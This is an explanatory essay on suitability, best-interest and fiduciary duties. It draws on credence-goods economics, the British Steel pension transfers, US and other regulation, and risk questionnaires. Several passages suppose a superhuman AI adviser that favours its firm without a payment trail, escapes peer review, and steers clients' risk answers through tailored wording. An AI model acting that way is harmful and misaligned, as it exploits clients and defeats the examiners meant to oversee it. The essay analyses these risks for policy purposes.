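# Suitability and best-interest duties for advisers who know far more than their clients

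## Why clients rely on advice they cannot check

Suitability, best-interest and fiduciary duties legally bind people who give advice for a living. In finance, they govern what brokers and investment advisers may recommend to investors. In medicine, related duties of loyalty, care and disclosure govern what physicians may propose to patients. Legislators, regulators and courts created these duties because clients, including patients, know much less than their advisers and have to act on the advice anyway. The duties developed for human advisers, whose work another human expert could in principle examine. AI systems now answer questions about money and health too, and it is unclear which duties would still protect clients if such a system knew more and argued better than any human expert.

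Under a suitability standard, a recommendation must fit the client's circumstances and aims, but it need not be the best one available. A best-interest standard, such as Regulation Best Interest, the US rule for brokers, requires a recommendation to serve the client's interest and forbids advisers to put their own interest first. A fiduciary duty requires someone who holds power over another person's interests to act for that person with loyalty and care. Trustees, lawyers and, in the United States, investment advisers owe this duty.

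### Credence goods

Economists classify goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives petrol as an example of an ordinary good, which everyone understands; clothes as a search good, which the buyer inspects before paying; and wine as an experience good, which the buyer can judge only by drinking it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added the credence good, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it, with repair services as the typical case. *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020) attributes the problem to two conditions: the customer lacks the expertise to assess what he needs, and it costs less to have one person do both the diagnosis and the work. The person who recommends the remedy therefore also sells it.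 The customer can usually tell afterwards whether a repair was sufficient, because the car runs again, but not whether it was necessary.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, distinguish three ways a seller can exploit a client who cannot check their advice. In undertreatment, a client who needs an elaborate service gets a cheap and insufficient one. In overtreatment, the client gets an elaborate service whose extra benefit is worth less than its extra cost. In overcharging, the client needs and gets the cheap service but pays for the expensive one.

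Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2017), in *Health Services as Credence Goods*, sent a test patient who needed no treatment to 180 dentists in Switzerland, and 50 of them (28 per cent) recommended treatment. An ordinary patient could not have told those 50 from the other 130. If he had accepted an unneeded filling, his teeth would have felt fine afterwards, much as they did before.

In 2017 the British Steel Pension Scheme, a workplace scheme whose sponsor was in financial difficulty, was restructured, and 7,834 members moved savings of £2.8 billion out of it. They gave up a guaranteed retirement income for a pot whose value depends on contributions and investment returns. UK law required anyone with a pension worth more than £30,000 to take regulated advice first, and about 95 per cent of those who left had taken it. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK regulator, had told advisers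 to assume that most such transfers would be unsuitable. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the British Steel Pension Scheme* (2022), the FCA later estimated that the advice was unsuitable in 47 per cent of cases and that in a further 32 per cent the file did not show whether it was suitable. Yet of the 288 members who answered the question in a 2017 survey, 263 believed that their adviser had their best interest at heart.

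That survey was done before most members could have seen any result. But a pension is also harder to judge than a car repair. It can take decades to see how it turns out, and in the meantime a rising market makes bad advice look good and a falling one makes good advice look bad. Darby and Karni's customer could observe only whether the repair was sufficient, and a pension client cannot observe even that for years.

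Clients cannot simply shop for better information because, as Arrow (1963) argued in *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care*, a buyer who knew enough to value a piece of information would already have it. Experience helps little, since people get few chances to learn from having a severe illness or leaving a pension scheme. Patients therefore rely on trust instead of testing a physician's advice, and they expect advice about further treatment to be free of self-interest. Arrow thought that other institutions, such as professional ethics and licensing, develop to compensate for such market failures, though with uneven success. Advisers' duties are institutions of the same kind. He also observed that the relationship depends on both sides believing that the physician knows more, and he allowed that the real difference may once have been small. Heavy reliance on an adviser is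 therefore weak evidence that the adviser is good.

### Knowledge, motive and influence

An adviser knows more than the client, may want something different from what the client wants, and can change what the client believes and wants. Legal rules often treat these three facts as a single problem, although they can occur separately.

Chiu and Karni describe a field experiment with taxis in Athens that comes close to isolating the effect of a customer's knowledge. Drivers took significantly longer detours with passengers who seemed not to know the best route. They had the same incentive to run up the fare with every passenger, so the difference came from what they thought the passenger knew. Chiu and Karni also cite a finding from the Swiss canton of Ticino, where the general population had a third more operations than physicians and their relatives. This evidence is weaker because medical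 families may differ from others in health or in their willingness to have surgery.

In the dental study, Gottschalk and colleagues measured dentists' spare capacity by the wait for the next free appointment. Dentists with spare capacity recommended needless treatment significantly more often. Spare capacity gives a dentist a motive to find work, but it might also be a sign of a worse dentist. The recommendations also varied so much that some were probably honest mistakes. In *Credence goods in the literature*, Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020) nonetheless class all the needless recommendations as fraudulent, which seems hasty.

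In theory, removing the motive can make the knowledge gap harmless. Suppose a cheap service costs the expert $c_L$ and sells at $p_L$, while an elaborate one costs $c_H$ and sells at $p_H$. If

$$p_H - c_H = p_L - c_L$$

the expert earns the same whichever he recommends, and he has no reason to lie. Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that competition will push prices toward this point when the client can verify which service he got. If the client cannot, but the expert is liable for insufficient work, a single uniform price does the same job. Both results also need clients who are alike, and a diagnosis and treatment so closely tied together that nobody goes elsewhere halfway. Those are strong assumptions. Chiu and Karni model a market in which clients differ in their patience and in the cost of getting a second opinion, and where suppliers have queues of different lengths. They find no equilibrium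 without fraud.

The British Steel advisers' margins were far from equal. Most advisers earned a fee only if the member transferred, and 79 per cent of the members who took advice did transfer. In October 2020 the FCA banned most charging of this kind, so an adviser must now usually charge the same whichever way the recommendation goes, which is roughly what the equation requires. But equal charges would not have fixed the failures of skill and effort, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer deliberately set aside. The FCA found that some firms had collected too little information about their clients and that others had saved time with formulaic advice.

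*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) applies the same model to AI experts. If clients can see that the AI aims to maximize the combined payoff of client and expert, the model predicts that they will expect no undertreatment, because undertreatment always reduces that total. The model still predicts overcharging, which moves money from client to expert without changing the total. These are predictions rather than results from the paper's experiments, and they depend on clients being able to see what the AI aims at, which most clients could not check.

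These models leave little room for influence, because their customers know what they want and reason correctly about the seller's incentives. Real clients are easier to influence. The National Audit Office describes a steelworker, under the pseudonym John, whose adviser guaranteed that his new pension would not lose money and that he could retire at 55. John signed after two twenty-minute meetings, and by 2020 the pension had fallen by £80,000. The FCA also found advisers who gave too much weight to members' desire to transfer and too little to the income they would need in retirement. Some members already wanted to transfer because they distrusted their employer, but an adviser who has helped create that desire can later cite it as the reason for his advice. An adviser can influence a client without having a conflict of interest or superior knowledge, since a sincere adviser who is wrong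 can be very convincing.

### What a client's consent does

A client's consent authorises the transaction. A patient's agreement keeps an operation from being a battery, and a scheme member's signature releases the pension. Consent can also permit a conflict of interest. A fiduciary may not ordinarily sit on both sides of a deal or take a private profit from the relationship, but a client who knows of the conflict can agree to it, within limits that vary from one body of law to another.

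The two functions of consent require different knowledge. To authorise a pension transfer, a steelworker had to understand that he was exchanging a guaranteed income for one that could fall. To accept a conflict of interest, he would have had to understand that his adviser earned nothing by advising him to stay, and to estimate how much this had biased the recommendation. Judging the conflict is harder because it requires some idea of what an adviser without it would have said. A client who could work that out would hardly need the adviser, which is Arrow's point about information again. The adviser's influence weakens both kinds of consent, because the adviser supplies most of the beliefs on which the client bases his decision.

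### The superhuman adviser

A superhuman adviser is an AI adviser separated from humans by four gaps at once. The knowledge gap already exists between clients and human advisers, but a superhuman adviser knows more about the subject than every human expert, including anyone the client might ask for a second opinion. The prediction gap means that the system can forecast what the client will believe, accept and regret better than any human adviser could, and perhaps better than the client can. The persuasion gap means that it can change the client's mind more reliably than any human can, toward good choices or bad ones. The peer gap means that no human can review the work and judge whether it was good.

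A little knowledge can make a client easier to exploit if the adviser can tell what the client believes. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe a model by Hyndman and Ozerturk in which some clients arrive with a rough idea of how serious their problem is, and the expert can see what they think. Among clients who place a high value on fixing a major problem, the expert most often cheats those who already fear the worst, because they are readiest to believe an expensive diagnosis. Clients who know nothing are cheated less often, and those with reassuring information least often.

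Conflicts of interest are deliberately left out of the four gaps because capability alone does not determine whether an adviser has one. A superhuman adviser might take no commission and have no stake in the client's choice, or it might serve the firm that built it in ways that would not appear in any payment record.

The four gaps differ in size in current AI systems. A system that can recall more pharmacology than any single physician may know a patient only through what he types, and human specialists can still tell whether many of its answers are right. Persuasive power also varies with the system and the task. There is no reason to expect the gaps to widen at the same rate, and a protection may fail against one but work against the others.

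### Who notices a broken rule

A duty protects a client only if somebody finds out when an adviser breaches it. For each rule, one can therefore ask who is supposed to notice a breach (the client, a professional peer, a regulator or court, or a competitor) and whether they still could if the adviser were superhuman.

All four worked poorly in the British Steel case, which involved ordinary human advisers. Only 25 per cent of the members who had been advised to transfer complained. The UK's compensation scheme judged the advice unsuitable in 95 per cent of the claims it received, although people with good grounds are more likely to claim. Some steelworkers did not want to accuse a local adviser they knew personally, and others blamed themselves for the loss. Competition helped little because most advisers worked for contingent fees, so a second opinion would often have come from someone with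 the same reason to recommend a transfer. The regulator, the FCA, had no data on how many transfers members were requesting, and only five of an estimated 369 advice firms were large enough for it to deal with regularly. The Financial Regulators Complaints Commissioner, who reviews complaints against the regulators, found, like several earlier inquiries, that the FCA's response was not robust, proactive or timely enough.

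Expert review did work, but late. Reviewers with the right training could see that the advice was bad in about half the files they opened. Regulators and courts rely on such experts for most questions of quality, so if an adviser also knew far more than its peers, neither the experts nor the regulators and courts could judge those questions. A rival AI adviser might know enough to object, but the client would then have to decide which system to believe, with no better way to check the second than the first. An auditor could still check compliance with rules about payments, at least where there is a payment to find, because tracing a commission doesn't require judging whether the advice was sound.

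## What fiduciary, suitability and best-interest rules require

### Investment advisers: care and loyalty

The judges in the leading US case on advisers' duties did not have to decide whether the advice was good. In 1960 Capital Gains Research Bureau mailed a monthly investment report to about 5,000 subscribers, who each paid $18 a year. Six times between March and November, the firm bought a company's shares, recommended them in the report as a long-term investment, and sold its own holding at a profit after the price rose over the next few days. It did not tell subscribers about these trades. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, sought an injunction requiring the firm to disclose them. A district court and then an appeals court refused because the SEC had not proved that the firm intended to harm subscribers or that subscribers had lost money.

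In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Capital Gains Research Bureau* (1963), the US Supreme Court reversed the lower courts' decisions. The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 forbids any practice that "operates as a fraud or deceit" upon a client. The Court held that advisers are fiduciaries, and that an adviser who hides a conflict of interest violates this ban even if he means no harm and nobody loses money. The firm argued that it had honestly believed in its recommendations, but the Court considered this irrelevant. An adviser who profits from a quick rise in price may unknowingly favour shares likely to rise quickly, and nobody can reliably determine his motives afterwards.

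The SEC therefore had to prove only that the firm had made the trades and not disclosed them. An investigator with the firm's records could do that without knowing anything about the shares, so this part of the duty should remain enforceable even when the adviser knows far more than whoever checks on him. The remedy was weaker, because subscribers who learned of the trades would still have had to work out for themselves how far to discount the advice.

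Neither the Act nor the SEC's rules define the fiduciary duty. The SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019) divides the duty into a duty of care and a duty of loyalty.

The duty of care requires an adviser to ask an individual investor about her finances, her goals, and her experience and sophistication as an investor. He must usually ask again when something important changes, for example if she retires or her marital status changes. He must investigate an investment well enough that his advice does not rest on materially wrong or incomplete information, and he must reasonably believe that the advice is in her best interest, given her objectives and the portfolio he manages for her. If he also chooses the brokers who carry out her trades, he must seek the most favourable overall terms. How closely he must monitor the portfolio depends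 on the arrangement. An adviser who charges a regular percentage of the assets must monitor them fairly extensively, while one who sells a single financial plan for a single fee probably has no duty to monitor.

The duty of loyalty means an adviser must not put his own interest ahead of the client's. The SEC first proposed requiring him to put the client's interest "first", but it changed the wording after a trade group for asset managers objected that this was a very different requirement. The adviser must eliminate each conflict of interest or disclose it fully enough for the client to consent to it. Her consent does not excuse bad advice, because he must still serve her best interest.

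A client can limit the adviser's job, for instance to one part of her savings, but she cannot waive the fiduciary duty as a whole, however sophisticated she is. The SEC cites the American Law Institute's restatement of agency law to explain why. A client can examine the risks of a specific transaction before consenting to it, but she cannot foresee all the ways an agent might exploit a general release. This argument is stronger for more capable advisers, since a superhuman adviser could find uses for a general release that no client would think of.

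### Brokers: suitability

Brokers, who mainly sell securities for a commission, came under a different rule. The Advisers Act exempts brokers whose advice is incidental to their sales and who charge nothing extra for it. They answered instead to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry's self-regulatory body. FINRA's Rule 2111 requires a broker to have a reasonable basis for believing that a recommendation suits the customer, and it contains three tests.

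Under the reasonable-basis test, the broker must understand a product's risks and rewards and have grounds to think it suits at least some investors. Under the customer-specific test, he must have grounds to think it suits this customer, given a client profile that covers her age, finances, tax status, goals, experience, time horizon, need for ready cash and risk tolerance. Under the quantitative test, a series of trades must not be excessive taken together, even if each is suitable on its own. FINRA looks at how often the account turns over, how much the portfolio would have to earn to cover its trading costs, and whether the broker keeps selling holdings and replacing them. An examiner can work most of this out from account statements. To apply the other two tests, an examiner must understand the product, and the customer-specific test also requires an accurate client profile.

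In its 2012 guidance on suitability, FINRA told brokers that their recommendations must be consistent with the customer's best interests. It gave the example of a broker who broke the rule by recommending one product over another to earn a larger commission. It added that brokers need not recommend the cheapest product. The suitability rule therefore covered some self-interested advice, but proving such a violation required showing why the broker had chosen the product. The Supreme Court had not required that kind of proof from the SEC in its case against an investment adviser.

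Since June 2020, Rule 2111 has not applied to recommendations that Regulation Best Interest (Reg BI) covers. The rule still governs recommendations to institutions and to other customers outside Reg BI, such as small businesses and charities.

### Brokers: Regulation Best Interest

Reg BI requires a broker to act in a retail customer's best interest when making a recommendation, and not to put his own or his firm's interest ahead of hers. The current text, *Regulation best interest* in the US government's online code of regulations (eCFR), does not define "best interest". A broker satisfies the rule by meeting four obligations.

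The disclosure obligation requires the broker to tell the customer in writing, before or at the time of the recommendation, that he is acting as a broker, what she will pay, any limits on the products he may recommend, and all material facts about his conflicts of interest. The care obligation keeps the structure of FINRA's three tests but raises the standard from suitability to best interest. It also expressly requires the broker to understand and weigh costs.

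The conflict obligation requires the firm to write and enforce policies for finding and dealing with conflicts. Disclosure is enough for most of the firm's own conflicts, but the firm must mitigate incentives that might lead an individual salesperson to put his own or the firm's interests ahead of the customer's. It must eliminate sales contests, quotas, bonuses and non-cash rewards that depend on selling particular securities within a limited period. Ordinary commissions remain lawful. Finally, the compliance obligation requires policies designed to achieve compliance with the whole rule.

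The duty to mitigate covers only the incentives of a "natural person" who works for the broker. If a firm replaced its sales staff with an AI system that favoured the firm's most profitable products, the conflict would be the firm's own, and the firm could usually keep the conflict if it disclosed it. The care obligation would still forbid recommendations that put the firm's interests ahead of the customer's, but an examiner would have no salesperson's pay plan to read and would have to find the bias in the recommendations themselves.

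### One fund sale under three standards

Suppose that a client has 100,000 dollars to invest for 20 years. Her adviser offers a fund that tracks a broad share index and costs 1.2 per cent a year. A near-identical fund tracks the same index for 0.1 per cent. Assume that the shares return 6 per cent a year before costs, and that the fund's annual cost $f$ simply comes off that return. In dollars, the client ends with

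$$100{,}000 \times (1 + 0.06 - f)^{20}$$

She would end up with about 255,400 dollars in the expensive fund and 314,700 in the cheap one. The difference is 59,300 dollars, or 19 per cent of the cheap fund's total. At a return of 4 or 8 per cent the dollar amount changes, but the share she loses stays between 18 and 20 per cent. She may well never notice the loss, because the expensive fund would still more than double her money.

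A pure suitability standard permits a broker to sell the more expensive of two index funds to a client who can invest for 20 years. An index fund suits that client, and the standard does not require the broker to compare the two funds. FINRA Rule 2111 does not itself require him to disclose his commission. Under FINRA's 2012 guidance, he would break the rule if he chose the expensive fund for the commission, but someone would have to prove that this was his reason.

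Under Reg BI, a broker must disclose costs and conflicts and be able to justify his recommendation. When the SEC adopted the rule, it explained that a broker who recommends the more expensive of the reasonably available alternatives needs grounds to believe that other factors justify the price. Two funds that hold the same shares differ in almost nothing but price, so a broker whose firm sells both will rarely have such grounds. The result is less clear if the firm sells only the expensive fund, because Reg BI does not require a firm to sell every product, and the firm's range determines much of what the broker compares. The firm must disclose that its range is limited and prevent those limits from leading its brokers to put the firm's interest ahead of the client's.

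An investment adviser's fiduciary duty does not always require him to recommend the cheapest product. According to the SEC, he may recommend a more expensive one if he reasonably concludes that other factors outweigh the cost, and he may not pick the cheapest without further analysis. The SEC gives the example of an adviser who recommends a costly private equity fund to an experienced client with a high risk tolerance because it gives her access to a kind of asset that her portfolio lacks. The 1.2 per cent index fund offers no comparable benefit, so recommending it would normally breach the duty of care, even if the adviser disclosed his commission and the client agreed to it.

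Reg BI and the fiduciary duty lead to similar results at the time of the sale but differ afterward. A broker owes the duty under Reg BI when he makes the recommendation, while an investment adviser with an ongoing relationship must keep monitoring the client's investments. If the cheap fund opens only after five years, an adviser who then moves the client into it leaves her with about 298,700 dollars at the end, before any tax on the switch. She would have 43,300 dollars less if she had stayed in the original fund.

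The example is easy because anyone can compare two fees for the same shares. The less alike two products are, the more the decision depends on the "other factors", and an adviser who knows more than his examiners can always name some. A superhuman adviser might be right about them, but an examiner who could not tell would have little evidence except the price difference and the adviser's own explanation.

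Other jurisdictions write more of the comparison into their rules. The EU's investment-services directive, MiFID II, requires firms to act in clients' best interests and to assess suitability, including the client's ability to bear losses. A regulation made under it also requires firms to assess whether an equivalent product would meet the client's needs, taking cost and complexity into account, so an adviser would have to consider the 0.1 per cent fund before recommending the 1.2 per cent fund. The UK's Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. It also requires a product's price to bear a reasonable relation to its benefits, which puts pressure on the company that runs the 1.2 per cent fund as well as on the adviser who sells it.

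Section 961B of Australia's Corporations Act requires an adviser to act in the client's best interests. The version enacted in 2012 also lists steps that satisfy the duty if the adviser can prove he took them. These include reasonably investigating products that might meet the client's needs and declining to advise where he lacks expertise. A reviewer can easily spot a missing step in a file, but an adviser can complete every step and still give poor advice.

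### The Labor Department and retirement advice

The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) also governs retirement savings in the United States. An adviser who counts as a fiduciary under ERISA faces a stricter rule than one under the Advisers Act. He generally may not receive pay that varies with his advice unless he meets the conditions of an exemption.

The Department of Labor answered that question in 1975 with a five-part test, which Mondaq's *What's Old Is New Again* (2026) sets out. A person is an investment-advice fiduciary only if he

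1. advises on the value of investments or recommends buying or selling them,
2. does so on a regular basis,
3. does so under a mutual agreement or understanding with the client that
4. the advice will be a primary basis for investment decisions and
5. the advice will be tailored to the client's particular needs.

All five parts must hold, and the second typically excludes advice on one of the largest financial decisions that many people make. A worker who leaves a job or retires can roll her savings over from the employer's plan into an individual retirement account, typically only once. The National Law Review's *Back to the Future* notes that one-time advice on such a rollover will typically not make the adviser a fiduciary. One-off advice like the British Steel members received would probably fail the same test.

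The Department has tried for more than 15 years to widen the definition. Its 2016 rule would have held brokers to a fiduciary standard when they advised on retirement accounts, but a federal appeals court struck it down in 2018. In 2020 the Department issued an exemption, PTE 2020-02, whose introduction reinterpreted "regular basis". Mondaq's *DOL Rolls Back 2024 Fiduciary Rule And 2020 Interpretation Of Five-Part Test* (2026) explains that, under this reading, a first recommendation to roll over savings could count if it began a continuing relationship. A federal court rejected that reading too.

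In April 2024 the Department replaced the five-part test with a much broader rule. Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOL Restores Prior 401(k) Test After Biden Rule Axed* (2026) describes it as applying the highest legal standard of care to one-time rollovers. Two federal courts in Texas suspended the rule in July 2024, before it took effect, and in November 2025 the Department, under a new administration, stopped defending it. On 12 March 2026, in *Federation of Americans for Consumer Choice v. United States Department of Labor*, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Texas vacated the rule on an unopposed motion. The Northern District of Texas did the same five days later.

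On 18 March the US Department of Labor (2026) restored the 1975 test and announced that it had no current plans for a new rule. Daniel Aronowitz, who runs its benefits-security arm, argued that the 2024 rule had wrongly treated brokers and insurance agents as fiduciaries when they had no relationship of trust and confidence with the saver. He added that the SEC and state regulators already supervise them. Aronowitz gives too little weight to how quickly clients come to trust an adviser. Most of the British Steel members surveyed trusted their advisers, and one steelworker signed after two short meetings. He is partly right about existing supervision. Reg BI covers a broker's recommendation of an account, and the SEC applies the investment adviser's duty to rollover advice. But an agent who sells a fixed annuity, an insurance contract that is not a security, falls outside both and is governed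 mainly by state insurance law.

PTE 2020-02 itself remains in effect, without its introduction. According to Antonakakis (2026), in *DOL Rollover Requirements Under PTE 2020-02 Remain in Effect*, firms that rely on it must still analyse whether a rollover is in the client's best interest before recommending it, give the client the reasons in writing along with the services, fees and material conflicts, acknowledge in writing that they are fiduciaries, and review their compliance every year in a report that a senior executive certifies.

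On 23 November 2026, the Department of Labor proposed that fiduciaries who run retirement plans must act to maximize the interests of a plan's members, according to K&L Gates' *DOL Takes Another Swing At ESG* (2026). The existing rule only forbids them to subordinate those interests to other goals, much as the SEC's standard does for investment advisers. A duty to maximize is stricter, since a fiduciary can avoid subordinating members' interests and still miss the best investment. It is also harder to enforce, because an examiner has to know what the best investment would have been. The proposal does not change who counts as a fiduciary by giving advice, so the 1975 test still applies in late 2026.

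### Whether stricter duties change the advice

Two groups of economists have studied whether a stricter duty changes what advisers sell. Both looked at annuities, contracts that turn savings into income, which insurers sell largely through brokers paid by commission.

State courts disagree about whether brokers are fiduciaries, and Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi (2025) used this disagreement in *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* to study individual sales of deferred annuities, which start paying out at a later date. According to Retirement Income Journal, the data came from one large source in the annuity business, covered 2013 to 2015, and included sales by ordinary brokers and by people registered as both brokers and investment advisers. People with both registrations already owe a federal fiduciary duty when they act as advisers, so they offer a comparison group within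 each state. This helps separate the effect of the duty from other differences between states, such as richer or better-informed clients.

The duty raised clients' risk-adjusted returns by 0.25 percentage points and reduced the entry of affected firms into the market by 16 per cent. On 100,000 dollars earning 6 per cent a year, an extra 0.25 percentage points each year would add about 15,500 dollars over 20 years, roughly a quarter of the loss in the fund example.

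These results could arise in two ways. A duty might raise every firm's fixed costs, through lawyers and record-keeping, and so drive out good and bad firms alike. Or it might make bad advice more expensive to give, because bad advice leads to lawsuits. Bhattacharya and colleagues built a model to separate the two effects and found that both occurred. When they simulated still stricter duties, the quality of advice kept improving. The simulations depend on the model and go beyond the duties that states imposed, so they are weaker evidence than the measured difference in returns.

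Egan, Ge and Tang (2022), in *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty*, examined variable annuities, whose value depends on the investments inside them. Insurers typically pay brokers higher commissions for selling more expensive annuities. Sales were four times as sensitive to brokers' interests as to investors'. After the Labor Department proposed its fiduciary rule, sales of high-expense annuities fell by 52 per cent. Egan and colleagues reported in their 2020 draft that part of the change came from insurers making low-expense products relatively more available. Investors' average expenses fell by 10 per cent, according to the same draft, as quoted in ThinkAdvisor's *The Fiduciary Rule Was Great for Variable Annuity Buyers* (2020).

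Differences in sales before and after a proposal can reflect other changes in the market. A general slump in annuities might explain a fall in sales but would not obviously explain why buyers moved towards cheaper products, so that shift is better evidence that the rule had an effect. The rule ended too soon to tell whether the improvement would have lasted once firms learned to work around it.

Both studies measured advice by returns or expenses, which an outsider can calculate. They provide less evidence about advice whose quality is hard to quantify, such as advice on whether to buy an annuity at all.

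The financial industry mainly objects that a stricter duty raises the cost and legal risk of serving clients, which leads advisers to drop those with modest savings. The 16 per cent fall in entry gives this some support. But Bhattacharya and colleagues reported in an earlier draft that the duty did not reduce the volume of annuity sales, so the remaining firms seem to have taken up the business. Egan reported no evidence that the 2016 rule had forced smaller investors out of the market (InvestmentNews, *Obama-era fiduciary rule cut sales of expensive annuities*). The Insured Retirement Institute, which represents the annuity industry, disagreed with the study's conclusions.

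Annuity sales fell after the proposal. Some people who did not buy may have lost advice they needed, while others may have avoided a product they did not need, but sales figures cannot distinguish the two groups. Egan and colleagues used a model to estimate that investors gained on average, even after allowing for the drop in sales. Some savers could still have lost their adviser, most likely those with the least money, because a small account brings in little revenue to cover the added cost of a human adviser's time. AI advice could weaken this objection because each additional conversation costs the provider little, although the provider would still bear the legal risk.

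## Risk questionnaires and the circularity of the client profile

Under FINRA's customer-specific suitability test, Reg BI and the investment adviser's duty of care, an examiner compares a recommendation with a description of the client. Anyone can look up what a fund costs, but the client has to describe her own attitude to risk, usually in answer to the adviser's questions.

### From answers to a portfolio

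Most firms use a questionnaire to build the client's profile. The US broker Charles Schwab publishes its questionnaire and scoring, and *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (Cho, Bae and Kim, 2026) summarises the seven questions. Two ask how long the client will invest and over how many years she will spend the money. The other five ask how much she knows about investing, how willing she is to take risks, which investments she has owned, what she would do after a loss, and what range of outcomes she would accept.

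In Schwab's *Investor Profile Questionnaire*, the client adds up points for a time-horizon score and a risk-tolerance score. A grid combines the two scores into one of five bands, from conservative to aggressive, each with its own investment strategy. For Schwab's automated service, the *Guide to risk profiles* classes a portfolio with 37 per cent in shares as "Moderately Conservative". The guide also tells clients to find their risk profile by checking what percentage of their portfolio is in shares, so a client who does this will always find that her portfolio matches her profile.

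Portfolio theory has a standard formula for the step from attitude to allocation. Suppose that a client puts a share $w$ of her savings into the stock market and the rest into a safe asset. Let $\mu$ be the return she expects from shares in excess of the safe return, $\sigma^2$ the variance of that return, and $\gamma$ her risk aversion. Her expected gain grows with $w$, but the variance of her portfolio grows with $w^2$, so she values the portfolio at

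$$w\mu - \frac{\gamma}{2}w^2\sigma^2$$

This is largest when

$$w = \frac{\mu}{\gamma\sigma^2}$$

If shares have an expected excess return of 4 per cent and a volatility of 18 per cent, a client with a risk aversion of 4 should hold about 31 per cent of her savings in shares, and a client with a risk aversion of 2 about 62 per cent. If shares then fell by 40 per cent, the more cautious client would lose about $12,300 of every $100,000 in savings, and the other about $24,700.

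These two clients might describe themselves in much the same way. If each faced a coin toss that would raise or lower her wealth by 10 per cent, then under the same assumptions the bolder client would pay 1 per cent of her wealth to avoid it and the cautious client would pay 2 per cent. Few people know which of the two they would pay, yet the bolder client should hold twice as much in shares as the cautious one.

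No question on Schwab's form measures $\gamma$ directly. Firms differ in how many points they give each answer and which portfolio they assign to each score band. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) cites research reporting that automated advisers turn short questionnaires into portfolios in very different ways.

### How stable the answers are

Bakshi and colleagues used the US Survey of Consumer Finances, whose interviewers asked the same people the same question about financial risk in 2007 and 2009. Respondents chose one of four statements, from being willing to take substantial risks to being unwilling to take any. Of 3,712 people, 41 per cent chose a different statement the second time. The correlation between the two answers was 0.47, where 1 would mean that people ranked in exactly the same order both times.

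The financial crisis fell between the two interviews, so some people had good reason to change their minds. But the average answer barely changed, and a smaller study without a crisis gave similar results. In that study, 171 people in Basel and Berlin rated their willingness to take financial risks from 0 to 10, twice, six months apart. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.57, and 36 per cent of people changed their rating by two points or more. Neither study can fully separate careless answers from real changes of attitude.

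The answers do predict behaviour to some extent. In the 2007 survey data, households whose answers were one statement apart differed by about 10 percentage points in the share of their financial assets held in stocks, after Bakshi and colleagues controlled for age, wealth and other facts. The 0-to-10 rating in the 2022 survey predicted much less, with a difference of only 0.9 percentage points for each point on the scale. People are slow to rearrange their investments, so their holdings are a rough test of their attitudes. Even so, a single answer is weak evidence for doubling someone's exposure to the stock market.

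### How much depends on the adviser

If advisers followed the profile closely, clients with similar profiles would hold similar portfolios whoever advised them. Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues (2017), in *Retail Financial Advice*, tested this with records of more than 10,000 advisers and their 800,000 clients at four large Canadian financial institutions. Advisers did respond to risk tolerance. On average, the least tolerant clients held 40 per cent of their portfolios in risky assets and the most tolerant held 80 per cent. But individual portfolios varied widely around these averages. The clients' recorded traits, including risk tolerance, age, time horizon and financial knowledge, together explained only 12 per cent of the variation.

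The adviser's identity alone explained 22 per cent of the variation in clients' risky share. The adviser's identity and the client's traits together explained 30 per cent. Moving from an adviser at the 25th percentile to one at the 75th changed a client's risky share by 20 percentage points, half the gap between the least and most risk-tolerant clients.

Clients might choose advisers who resemble them, in which case the adviser's identity would partly reflect client traits that the firms had not recorded. Foerster and colleagues therefore looked at clients whose adviser had died, retired or resigned. These clients' portfolios moved away from the typical holdings of the old adviser's clients and towards those of the new adviser's clients. This is good evidence that advisers caused much of the difference, although most of the variation between clients remained unexplained. If advisers had also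 influenced the risk tolerance on file, even the 12 per cent would overstate the clients' own part.

An adviser's own portfolio strongly predicted what his clients held. In the working-paper version, Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues (2014) suggested that advisers project their own preferences and beliefs onto their clients. An adviser who does this may be sincere, so a rule about commissions would not stop him.

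Language models may have a similar bias. Cho and colleagues had three older models take Schwab's questionnaire 100 times each, answering as an investor they were told nothing about. GPT-4o scored as moderately aggressive, while Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 scored as moderate. All three changed their answers when given details such as the investor's age or wealth. The experiment did not test whether a model's default answers affect its advice to others, but they could when a client provides little information.

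### The adviser's part in the profile

An adviser typically chooses the questions, explains the risks and interprets the answers. He then recommends a portfolio, and an examiner judges it against the client profile the adviser helped produce. If the adviser could have obtained a different profile from the same client, a match between profile and portfolio shows only that he was consistent. One client's file could support 31 or 62 per cent in shares, depending on how she came to give her answers.

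A falsified profile is the easiest distortion to catch. If a client says she cannot afford to lose money and her adviser lists her risk tolerance as aggressive, a recording of the conversation, her copy of the form or her own testimony can prove the falsification. An examiner needs no knowledge of investments to see the discrepancy, so this check would still work against a superhuman adviser.

A questionnaire can accurately record an answer that a leading question has skewed. One question in the *Investor Profile Questionnaire* from Manulife, a Canadian firm, is what the client would do if she could improve her chances of better returns "by taking more risk". It mentions the higher returns but not the larger possible losses. The rest of the form is more balanced. Another question is about a 20 per cent fall, and a third shows the lowest and highest returns of three portfolios.

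An examiner can at least read a printed form, and a researcher can test it by giving different wordings to randomly chosen groups. An AI adviser that words its questions differently for every client leaves the examiner no fixed form to read. If it could also predict how each client would respond to each wording, it could steer the client's answers without asking any question that looked unfair in the transcript.

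Preferences that form during the conversation are even harder to police, because there may be no earlier preference to compare them with. Many clients have never thought about how they would react to a large loss. According to Schwab's *Finding the Right Asset Allocation*, the questionnaire will help the client "define" her attitude toward risk, and that is probably what happens. An adviser can shape that attitude without saying anything false, by choosing which facts to show. Economists model this as Bayesian persuasion.

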